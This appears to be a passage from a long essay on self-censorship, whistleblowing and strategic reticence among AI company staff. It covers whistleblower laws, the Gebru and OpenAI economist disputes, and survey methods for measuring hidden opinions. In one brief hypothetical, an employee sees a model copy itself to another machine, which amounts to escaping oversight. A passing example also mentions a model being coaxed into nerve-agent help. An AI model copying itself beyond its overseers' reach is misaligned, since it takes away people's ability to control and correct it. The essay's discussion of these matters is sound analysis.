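| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Only if the danger is catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
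| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health, public safety or national security is "substantial and specific" |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force | Workers who report breaches of the Act | Not as such |

The EU rules are broader than they appear because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores one may be breaking the law. In Britain, where many DeepMind employees work, the law protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It also overrides contract terms that would prevent such reports. However, a 10% chance of disaster might not count as "likely".

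Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues regard it as the strongest American proposal. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that there was a danger. She could report it inside or outside the company, and could take a retaliation claim to court even if her contract required private arbitration. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body; it is unclear whether current federal law would protect her at all. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

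Much would depend on the word "specific." Priya, who saw a particular model copy itself to another machine, could probably describe a specific danger. Ruth might not qualify, because her 10% concerns AI as a whole over twenty years. This limits the law, but one that protected every general fear would also protect employees who handed over confidential documents because they felt vaguely uneasy.

The American measures also mainly cover reports to officials and managers. They offer little to someone who, like Coxon, wants to warn the public. They wouldn't help Colin either, because he wants to report that a danger is smaller than people think. Laws against financial fraud might protect him if his company were deceiving investors about how powerful its models are, but an ordinary disagreement about risk would not be enough.

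### Staying and leaving

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In their letter, published the same day, Korbak and two other researchers who had just lost their jobs at OpenAI instead urged their former colleagues "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

Someone who leaves can usually speak more freely, as Hinton did, and the public has less reason to suspect her of advertising. She also stops contributing her skills to work she thinks is dangerous, and stops lending her reputation to a company that may have been using her presence to reassure people.

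Some people leave because speaking up inside has failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes sending a proposal about military uses of AI to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, and Turner felt he could no longer stay in good conscience. Liguori asked to discuss Google's work for Israel at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She and more than 600 colleagues also signed a petition to Google's chief executive, without success. Both stories come from people who gave up, though. Employees who changed a decision from inside have less reason to write about it, and may not be allowed to.

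The main argument for staying is that insiders learn about dangers first. A researcher who resigns in October will know little about the model her company trains in December. The company may also replace her with someone who worries less, and if all the worried employees leave, nobody will be left to object when the company decides what to release.

Her departure can also silence others. If one of Granovetter's ten researchers resigns and she was the only one willing to speak first, the other nine stay silent. But a resignation can also encourage others to speak if they still consider the person who left one of them. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all spoke publicly about Anthropic after Coxon left.

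An employee who stays at her company to influence it has a weak argument for staying if she never speaks up. She should be able to name something she has said that might have changed a decision, and something that would make her leave. Otherwise she may be giving up the freedom to speak as an outsider without using her access inside the company. She might still have good personal reasons to stay. Inés would lose her visa if she left, and it would be unfair to ask as much of her as of a citizen with savings.

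Employees who stay can also act together. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind's London office, with about 1,200 employees, will soon vote on whether to form a union. The organisers are mainly concerned about military and authoritarian uses of AI, and want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Two of them spoke to Steinhorn anonymously and cited a Serbian student movement that had no visible leader. Such a movement gives managers nobody in particular to punish. If the union won a written right of refusal, an engineer could turn down a project without first finding out how many colleagues would do the same.

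## Sceptics and critics who keep quiet

Most of the employees who have protested at OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought their companies were too careless. A sceptical colleague like Colin may keep quiet because he thinks the alarm about catastrophe is overdone. A critic may accept Ruth's 10% and still think that researchers study catastrophe badly, or that talking about it so much distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

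### Doubters inside AI companies

It is hard to find employees of any leading AI company who say under their own names that they hide doubts about high risk estimates or short timelines (forecasts that AI will transform the world within a few years). There may be few such people, since someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to join a company trying to build it, or they may be hiding their doubts successfully. Journalists also have less reason to write about them than about someone like Coxon, because an engineer who resigns and says that nothing terrible is about to happen makes a weaker story. For now, the belief that these companies silence their sceptics rests mostly on guesses about what working there is like.

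Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, comes fairly close to being a critic who kept quiet. She told Tiku in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) that AI companies sometimes dwell on a future "where every worker gets automated one day". She thinks they neglect other effects, such as worse jobs, or employers using AI as permission to restructure. But she doesn't say she hid this opinion while she worked at OpenAI.

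Pressure can also start before anyone has a job to lose. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic one day, and that this can narrow what academics study and recommend. A student with that hope might drop a paper that doubts catastrophe, or equally one that accuses Anthropic of recklessness. If she drops the paper because she expects the company to understand it and dislike it, she is acquiescing, as Anton did. She isn't hiding anything if she has just become more interested in the questions the companies ask.

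Outside the companies, sceptics and critics often speak freely. In January 2024 AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several named researchers who objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, had declined to take part because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" view for granted, so the results don't include his estimate. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, and called the survey's treatment of extinction "baseless speculation". Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether researchers were concerned, and that she had also written up the case against expecting extinction.

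Critics can reach large audiences too. In December 2025 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote at NeurIPS called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that an audience member complained that the immediate harms she raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already well known. She replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead.

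Tufekci was complaining about attention. Someone whose subject is crowded out can still speak freely, and those who listen may understand her, but most people are listening to something else. That can be bad for the public without being silencing. Tufekci would be smothering her own testimony if she stopped discussing chatbot addiction because hearers took any mention of it as a claim that extinction is impossible.

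### A critical paper and its possible funders

Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk has come from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Researchers who depend on these donors may hesitate to criticise ideas the donors care deeply about.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called the study of global catastrophes "vital" but argued that existing methods weren't fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They were critics of the field rather than sceptics about catastrophe. They mainly objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's oldest and most influential. They thought it built particular moral values into its analysis of risk.

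Carla Zoe Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published version was the twenty-eighth. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers argued fairly and improved the paper. Others alleged bad intentions or tried to stop its publication. Senior scholars told the authors privately that criticising central figures in EA could lose people their funding, for example from Open Philanthropy, a large donor. Cremer said she didn't know whether this fear was justified.

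Several funders replied under the post. One wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions, and another wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said his organisation wanted to pay for critiques of popular EA ideas. These replies are only moderately strong evidence that the senior scholars were wrong. Funders risk little by welcoming criticism in public, and even a sincere funder may find a proposal weak partly because he disagrees with it.

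One reader thought the paper was poor because it tried to cover too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. He said that funders are entitled to stop paying for bad arguments. This is true, but Cremer complained specifically that reviewers demanded far more proof from her than from authors with orthodox views. One could test this by giving reviewers two papers with equally good arguments and opposite conclusions.

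Some readers also misread the paper. One listed "arguments for degrowth" among its contents, and another objected that it never mentions economic growth. A third defended the first by quoting passages that seemed to favour halting some technologies. People who settle what a paper means by quoting it to each other are competent hearers, even if some of them misread it at first.

Cremer and Kemp published their paper, so it wasn't smothered. The people who kept quiet were those who thanked them in private for "standing in the firing line" but would not have dared to write such a paper, and those who agreed with them but asked not to be named. By Cremer's account, they were afraid of what might happen to them, not of being misunderstood. They resemble Nathan, the student who believed what he had heard about professors' marking. Whether they had good reason to be afraid depends on what the senior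 scholars knew, and Cremer doesn't report that any of those scholars named a researcher who had lost a grant.

Such fears last longer where there are few funders. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of holding a published criticism against its author. A researcher with only one possible funder then has a 30% chance of getting no funding. If she has five, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold it against her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Cremer wanted EA to break up its big funding bodies, which would help for this reason, though less than in this example if the new bodies shared advisers.

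### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental costs but not extinction. Google asked her to withdraw it, and by early December she had left the company. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said that Google fired her over an email to colleagues, while Jeff Dean, who ran AI research there, said that she had offered to resign and Google had accepted.

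Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints Gebru's email and Dean's reply. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing, and had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper. The criticisms were in a confidential document that her own manager could read aloud to her, and nobody would tell her who had written it. She sent a detailed response and, she says, the only answer was another order to retract.

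According to Dean, the authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it to the conference before the reviewers responded. He said the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways of reducing bias. He also said that Gebru then demanded the names of everyone consulted and the exact feedback, saying she would otherwise leave. The two accounts of how much notice Google had could both be true, since Gebru may have mentioned the project early and shared the finished paper late.

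Dean's objections are specific enough to show that someone at Google had understood the paper and disagreed with it. Google was also building such models and had an obvious interest in how people saw them. But if the company ignored Gebru's response altogether, that was worse than disagreeing, because a reviewer who thinks an author may know something will at least read her answer. If her complaint that her expertise had been "completely dismissed" is accurate, it describes testimonial quieting.

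Gebru, who is Black, asked whether feedback through a confidential document was standard or only happened "to people like me". Google could have answered by showing how it had treated other papers that arrived a day before a deadline. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the company was reacting to her and how much to the paper. AIWI notes that the order to withdraw the paper or take names off it applied to all the Google authors, which suggests that the content mattered. But the content and the speaker can both count against a warning, as they did in Naomi's case.

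She did not smother her testimony about language models, which she and her co-authors published. But her email begins by saying that she had stopped writing to that mailing list because she was harassed after posting there, which looks like testimonial withdrawal. She then advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "no one will listen", and to look for outside pressure, such as from Congress. Her reason here was futility. Managers may understand and believe a complaint, punish nobody for making it, and still do nothing, after which a sensible person may stop complaining. Such managers aren't incompetent hearers in Dotson's sense, because explaining the problem again wouldn't help.

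More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure from the company, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Gebru later founded her own research institute. So her departure made her better known, but an engineer with no reputation could not count on similar support.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, had left a year earlier and gave limits on publishing as one reason. Fortune (2024)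 reported that OpenAI broke up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane.

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo quoted by Futurism that he wanted the company to talk about "hard subjects", but that it should also "build solutions". *AI Politics 13*, by Saunders, summarises a 2026 New York Times article in which anonymous sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined studies of AI's environmental impact, gender and urban-rural gaps in ChatGPT use, ChatGPT's influence on careers, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane explained that "we want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics".

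OpenAI still publishes on jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change, and in June 2026 the company started a programme for outside economists. *The "How" and "Why"*, which explains how the OpenAI team chooses its topics, lists layoffs among them.

Both sides may be describing the same practice. Suppose a company runs ten equally careful studies, five with reassuring results and five with worrying ones. If it publishes all five reassuring studies but only one of the others, readers see five reassuring studies for every worrying one, although all six are accurate. To find out whether this has happened at OpenAI, outsiders would need a list of every study it started, including any it abandoned or didn't publish.

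The managers and economists apparently disagreed about what a company's researchers are for. Nobody in the dispute says that the managers misunderstood the economists. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, compared the situation to working for Exxon, which wouldn't let employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. An economist who accepts that rule when she takes the job is in Jeannette's position, but Cunningham evidently did not accept it.

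OpenAI could argue that the public would misread the results. Its report on jobs warns readers not to treat an occupation's exposure to AI as a forecast that the occupation will disappear, an easy mistake to make. If the company held a study back for fear of that mistake, it would be doing something like smothering. But it has the staff and audience to explain its results, and it profits from the delay, so there is reason to doubt this excuse.

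### Who holds power where

Neither worriers nor sceptics are at a disadvantage everywhere. Power varies from one setting to the next, roughly as follows:

| Setting | Who holds power | What a worrier risks | What a sceptic or critic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's research group, about 2014 | Supervisors who dismissed the danger | Ridicule | Little |
| A safety team at an AI company, 2026 | Senior staff, most of them worried | Little within the team | Seeming careless, and losing influence |
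| The same company's management | Executives with a product to sell | Dismissal, lawsuits, lost equity | The same, if the criticism hurts the product |
| A research group funded by EA donors | A few grant-makers | Little | Grants, or at least the fear of losing them |

When Cremer and Kemp published in 2021, worry about extinction was already orthodox among the donors who funded its study, though still odd in most AI departments. After 2023 it also became respectable at the top of the leading companies, so the change that year did not simply hand power from one side to the other. Gebru's dispute with Google doesn't fit this story, because people worried about extinction had no part in it. Those who wanted her paper withdrawn had more in common with managers who would rather not hear about extinction.

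A team that fears catastrophe may treat anyone who doubts the danger as a nuisance, but the company will care why he doubts it. If he thinks the danger is tiny because engineers will find AI easy to control, the public relations department will want to quote him. If he thinks it is tiny because the models are much less capable than the company tells investors, he may be less welcome there than Ruth, because her fears imply that the product works.

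So far, the people who have suffered the most serious documented penalties made claims that were bad for their employer. They include both people worried about extinction and critics of AI's present harms. There are no comparable documented cases of sceptics being punished for doubting the risk of extinction. This is some evidence that sceptics risk less by speaking out than the other two groups do, but there would be little record of sceptics who only lost influence in meetings.

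The same person can speak safely to one audience and be silenced by another. Gebru reminded her colleagues in an email that journalists and governments recognised her expertise, and complained in the same email that Google ignored it. Dotson's account allows for this because competence belongs to a particular audience and concerns a particular claim.

Speaking up can also be risky when the audience agrees with the speaker. Suppose Colin's company invites him to Washington to tell lawmakers that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. They would be delighted to hear it, but he also wants more testing for everyday faults, and when the last engineer gave them such a low figure, they cited it as proof that AI needs no testing at all. If Colin leaves out his estimate for that reason, he may be smothering it even though his listeners are the ones most eager to believe him. Ruth could have the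 same trouble with a donor who is certain that AI will kill everyone and hears her 10% as agreement.

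## Measuring what people do not say

Nobody knows how many people keep quiet as Ruth and Colin do. If nobody mentions catastrophe in a meeting about a new model, the minutes look the same whether people held back or had nothing to say. To count silences, a researcher has to learn both what people think and what they have said, and someone who hides an opinion from her colleagues may also hide it from the researcher.

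### Asking people whether they kept quiet

In October 2026, the communications firm Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers. According to Mousicos, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

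The article's headline says that these workers "stay quiet on safety", but the survey question was much broader. Someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy counts towards the 82% just as much as someone who thinks the next model could kill people. Mousicos also doesn't give the sample size or explain how the agency found its respondents. If the agency wrote to 2,000 people and 100 replied, 82 of whom had kept quiet, the true figure could be as low as about 4%. Unless the agency can rule out something like this, its survey shows only that some AI workers have held back at least once. Both reported reasons are also fears of punishment, so even an accurate 82% would be little evidence of testimonial smothering, which requires an audience that would misunderstand.

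Surveys of other academics show how much the wording matters. Clark, Jussim and colleagues cite a national survey of American faculty in a 2023 paper on censorship among scientists, and one of the paper's co-authors quotes the results in *Scientists Censoring Science*. A quarter of the faculty said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to censor themselves in academic publications. But 91% were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, in meetings, in presentations or on social media. The second figure is so much higher because it includes people who are only somewhat likely to censor themselves and covers four settings instead of one. Movchan's question was similarly broad, since it covered three kinds of concern and counted people who had stayed silent even once.

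Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, invited 4,603 professors to take a survey, and 470 answered at least some questions. The professors rated ten conclusions that their peers had described as taboo, mostly about race and sex. For each one, they said how confident they were that it was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a setting such as a conference. For nine of the ten, those who were more confident that the conclusion was true were also more reluctant to share their view. The exception was the claim that universities discriminate against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. Judging by what people said at conferences would therefore probably lead someone to underestimate how many psychologists believed the other nine conclusions.

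Tenure made almost no difference to professors' reluctance, which averaged 40.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 among those who probably had tenure and 40.6 among the others. Professors were much more afraid of attacks on social media and of ostracism than of being fired, and tenure doesn't protect anyone from either. If AI researchers are similar, laws against unfair dismissal may free fewer of them to speak than one would hope. But AI company employees can also lose equity, and people who feel reluctant may still speak.

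### The 3% who named existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team led from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team sent the survey to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team classed only 3.4% of these answers as being about existential risk, compared with 5.1% about hype and 10.6% about malicious use, the most common worry.

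The team's category is too narrow for this subject. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer in the disempowerment category was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems improve, which is a catastrophic-risk claim if the loss of control is permanent. The five categories together account for at most 12%, and probably less, because some answers fell into more than one. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting by hand and that it involved subjective judgement. She thinks the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

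This is fairly good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers privately fear extinction above everything else. Many may leave extinction out simply because they doubt that AGI is coming. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

However, the survey doesn't show whether people who fear catastrophe keep quiet about it. Ruth might answer "misuse" because misuse is already happening and she thinks a catastrophe will probably be avoided. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and a person could give that answer and still worry most about jobs. The two surveys' answers may also be biased in opposite directions. AI Impacts asked directly about extinction, and Scientific American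 reports that some researchers suspect its funding from effective altruists influenced how it framed such questions. An open question like UCL's will miss any worry that doesn't come to mind first.

O'Donovan and colleagues also didn't ask what people had said at work. The figure would be 3% whether those respondents talk openly about extinction or have mentioned it only to the survey team, so it doesn't show how many of them are silencing themselves. The same goes for the 5% who chose hype. The team warns that people who answer such surveys may not be typical, a weakness that Field's smaller survey shares. In the O'Donovan survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so it provides less evidence about AI companies.

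### Private and public answers

A more direct test is to compare what people say in private with what they say under their own names. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) reports an experiment in which college students expressed different views on sensitive political subjects in public and in private. According to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, the public statements were 30 to 50% less informative about what the students really thought.

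A researcher could try something similar at an AI company. Suppose 400 employees receive the same questionnaire, and a random half learn that the company newsletter will print their answers with their names. If 40% of the anonymous half put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, but only 22% of the named half do, then the prospect of publicity accounts for 18 percentage points. On a team like Colin's, more people might claim to be worried when their colleagues can see the answer. Some of the named half would probably refuse to take part, so the researcher would have to count refusals too.

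Outside experiments, signed letters provide some evidence. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of that month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is close to a minimum for how many employees agreed with it, since few people sign a letter they disagree with, though some may have signed because their boss did. The count is little evidence of what other employees thought, since they may have been afraid to sign, opposed the letter, or never seen it.

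In Movchan's survey, 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. A much smaller share of employees signed the July letter, but fear may not explain the difference, since supporting a pause in a survey commits people to nothing and the letter asked for something milder. A conditional pledge would better measure how many people would act if others did too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for researchers at the leading laboratories, who would promise to walk out only once a set condition was met.

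Researchers can also compare what people say before and after they leave a job. Hinton said that he couldn't talk freely about the dangers of AI while Google paid him. But people who resign are not typical of those who stay, and they may have left because they had just changed their minds about the risks. Silence after leaving is also hard to interpret, because many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had secretly promised never to criticise it.

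The best evidence would come from people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Suppose a company closes an office of 40 researchers. Four of them had publicly warned of catastrophe before the closure, and 14 have done so a year later. At a similar office that stayed open, the number who had spoken out rose from four to six. The news that year probably explains two of the ten new warnings at the closed office, and freedom from the employer may explain the other eight. Eight could be an underestimate, because some of the 40 will have new employers to please.

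### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common an opinion is without revealing who holds it. The researcher randomly divides participants into two groups. The control group sees a list of harmless statements, and each member reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with one sensitive statement added to the list. Participants never report which statements they counted, so they can include the sensitive one without giving themselves away. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view.

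Suppose the harmless statements are that the respondent has taught at a university, reviews papers for conferences, used AI to write code this week and owns a bicycle. The added statement is "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe." If the control group averages 2.10 and the other group 2.45, the difference is 0.35, so about 35% of people hold the view.

This estimate is imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. If 25% said yes to the direct question, the 10-point gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance rather than to people hiding their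 view.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a list experiment typically needs about 14 times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise. With 1,000 respondents, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting an error in the direct answers only if it were larger than 16 percentage points. Even if all 4,260 people in the UCL survey had taken part in the list experiment above, the margin of error would have been about 6 points. A list experiment in a single office would usually involve far fewer people, so it could detect that people were hiding their views only if very many of them were.

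Researchers can make the method more precise by giving each group two lists, with the sensitive statement on a different list for each group. This roughly halves the variance and reduces the 12-point margin to about 9 points. They can also ask the direct question first and give the lists only to people who say no.

The method also depends on two assumptions, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out while adapting it to AI models. People must report their totals honestly, and the sensitive statement must not change how they answer the others. An engineer for whom all five statements are true has a reason to misreport her total, because a total of five reveals that the sensitive statement is true for her. Including a harmless statement that few people could agree with makes this situation less likely.

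Blair and colleagues compared thirty years of list experiments with direct questions on many subjects and found that direct answers were typically wrong by less than 10 points, a smaller gap than one might expect. The gap was larger in authoritarian countries, where people overstated their support for the regime by an average of 14.2 points, according to the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport a sensitive opinion only if they have some person or organisation in mind, think it could learn their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and fear some harm if they give another. Direct questions are probably more trustworthy in universities than inside AI companies, because a professor answering a survey from UCL may meet none of these conditions, while an employee who fills in a survey on her company laptop may meet all four.

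One of their examples also shows that people can hide just one part of an answer. After the 2007 elections in Kenya, the two methods gave similar estimates of how many voters had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Similarly, an AI company employee might readily admit that she fears catastrophe and hide only her belief that her own company is making one more likely.

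People can also avoid a question without lying. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) leaves "don't know" out of its direct questions because people with stigmatised opinions may choose it to conceal them. Omitting it would be harder to justify in a survey about AI catastrophe, where "don't know" is often the honest answer.

Comparing list experiments with direct questions can fail altogether if worriers and sceptics both hide their views. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) deals with this kind of problem. Suppose 20 worried engineers at one company deny being worried, while 20 sceptics at another falsely claim to be worried. A direct question to both companies together gives the right total, and so does a list experiment, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that everyone was honest, although 40 people had misreported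 their views. She could look at each company separately, but that requires even larger samples.

Finally, a list experiment about beliefs doesn't show why people hide them. To study smothering, researchers could use "I have kept a worry about AI to myself because my colleagues would misunderstand it" as the sensitive statement, and run a second version about doubts. Even then, respondents might be wrong that their colleagues would misunderstand.

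### What hearers infer from the voices they hear

Suppose half of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 20% of the worried ones say what they think, compared with 60% of the others. Then 10 worried researchers and 30 unworried ones speak, so 25% of those who speak are worried. Someone who takes them as a fair sample will think that worry is half as common as it is. If the rates are reversed, 75% of those who speak are worried, and she will overestimate how common worry is.

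| Worried researchers out of 100 | Worried who speak | Unworried who speak | Worried share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% (10 people) | 60% (30 people) | 25% |
| 50 | 60% (30 people) | 20% (10 people) | 75% |
| 10 | 60% (6 people) | 20% (18 people) | 25% |

The first and last rows look the same to a hearer, although five times as many researchers are worried in the first. If she knew how often each side spoke, she could correct for the difference. In the first row, she would divide 10 by 0.2 and 30 by 0.6, and get 50 of each. Without those rates, listening to more researchers wouldn't help her tell the two rows apart.

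Silence distorts the apparent split of opinion only when one side is quieter than the other. If just 5% of each side spoke, listeners would still get the right split on average, but they would miss most of the arguments.

The direction of the distortion can depend on the setting. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI and draw attention to extreme threats, which would resemble the second or third row. A student in Montreal in 2014 may have been closer to the first. But some of the imbalance in the public debate arises because journalists choose whom to quote, so a sceptic who never appears in the newspapers may still be speaking every week.

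These errors can reinforce themselves. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) describes how self-censorship can create a false consensus, which then discourages others from disagreeing. Suppose that five of the ten worried speakers in the first row notice that they are outnumbered three to one and stop talking. The worried share of speakers then falls from 25% to about 14% (5 out of 35), although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

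## Strategic reticence

Marta, a lobbyist in Washington, thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. She wants Congress to make AI companies test their models more thoroughly. When she meets senators, she doesn't mention extinction and instead talks about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, which also worries her. This is strategic reticence, which means withholding or softening a claim because the speaker judges that doing so serves her aims better than stating it. If a researcher asked Marta whether she censored herself, she might well say no, because she considers choosing what to tell senators part of her job.

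### Reasons for saying less

Marta may be saving her credibility for a time when she needs it more. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, described the worry in an interview for Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues' *Climate change prediction* (2013): "if you cry wolf too often, then nobody believes you anymore". In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused people at NASA of wanting to create a panic, and hoped fewer people would listen next time. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

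The scientists had said only that a hole could form, so a fair reader would not have thought much less of them. How much credibility a speaker should lose depends on how bold her warning was. Even twenty years without a disaster should barely lower a hearer's confidence in Ruth's 10%. But suppose she had given a 90% chance of disaster within five years, and a hearer initially thought her figure and Colin's 0.1% equally likely to be right. After five years without a disaster, his confidence in her figure should fall from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.999), or about 9%. People who expect disaster soon therefore have good reason to worry about their credibility, while Ruth has reason to worry only if her hearers treat every unfulfilled warning as a false alarm.

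Marta may also hope to persuade senators in steps, starting with a danger they already recognise. In the discussion under Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an organiser for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says they once believed in this approach. They expected people who opposed AI for other reasons to start worrying about extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment usually come to care about animals too. PauseAI got "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, to share its material, but nobody responded. Its copyright campaigns also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does. This is some evidence against persuading people in steps, although the method may work better on a senator Marta meets every month than on strangers on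 Facebook.

Secrecy makes the most sense when the details are dangerous. If Priya discovers how to get a model to help make a nerve agent, she should tell the people who can fix it and keep the method out of her conference talk. The better her audience understood the method, the more dangerous it would be to publish. This reasoning justifies withholding the method, but not the fact that such methods exist, and it hardly ever applies to an estimate like Ruth's.

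Warnings can also encourage a race. A government that hears AI may soon be able to overpower humanity may decide it should build such a system before its rivals do. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with AI killing nearly everyone, J. D. Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might carry on. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was intent on racing. Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least discussing the real danger.

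Finally, a blunt speaker may not get a second meeting. The essay *lying is cowardice not strategy* attacks this kind of caution. In a reply, one defender of working with AI companies pointed out that the heads of the leading companies publicly acknowledge the risk, and that campaigners constantly cite them. The defender argued that campaigning would have been much harder if the leading companies had been Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, with bosses who called the danger "sci-fi nonsense". Another reader objected that this may be the wrong comparison.

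Sceptics can be strategic too. Colin wants more testing for everyday faults. If fear of catastrophe persuades his managers to pay for it, he could keep his 0.1% to himself simply because their fear is useful.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares thinks that people who make these calculations usually get them wrong. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. They still softened their message, and their boldest remarks were along the lines that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official, who already believed the stronger version, replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone "completely off the map", and that this could start in as little as three years.

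Soares uses "courage" to mean plainly naming what one thinks is the main problem. A speaker can do this without being rude, and can add that the senator is free to disagree. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial fails his test if she says that it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". Such softening may not work anyway, because, as one commenter points out, people hear about tiny chances of enormous disasters so often that they have learned to ignore them. Another commenter agrees with Soares about courage but doesn't share his near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, and suggests that each speaker find the position she can state without embarrassment. By that standard, Colin should say 0.1% just as plainly.

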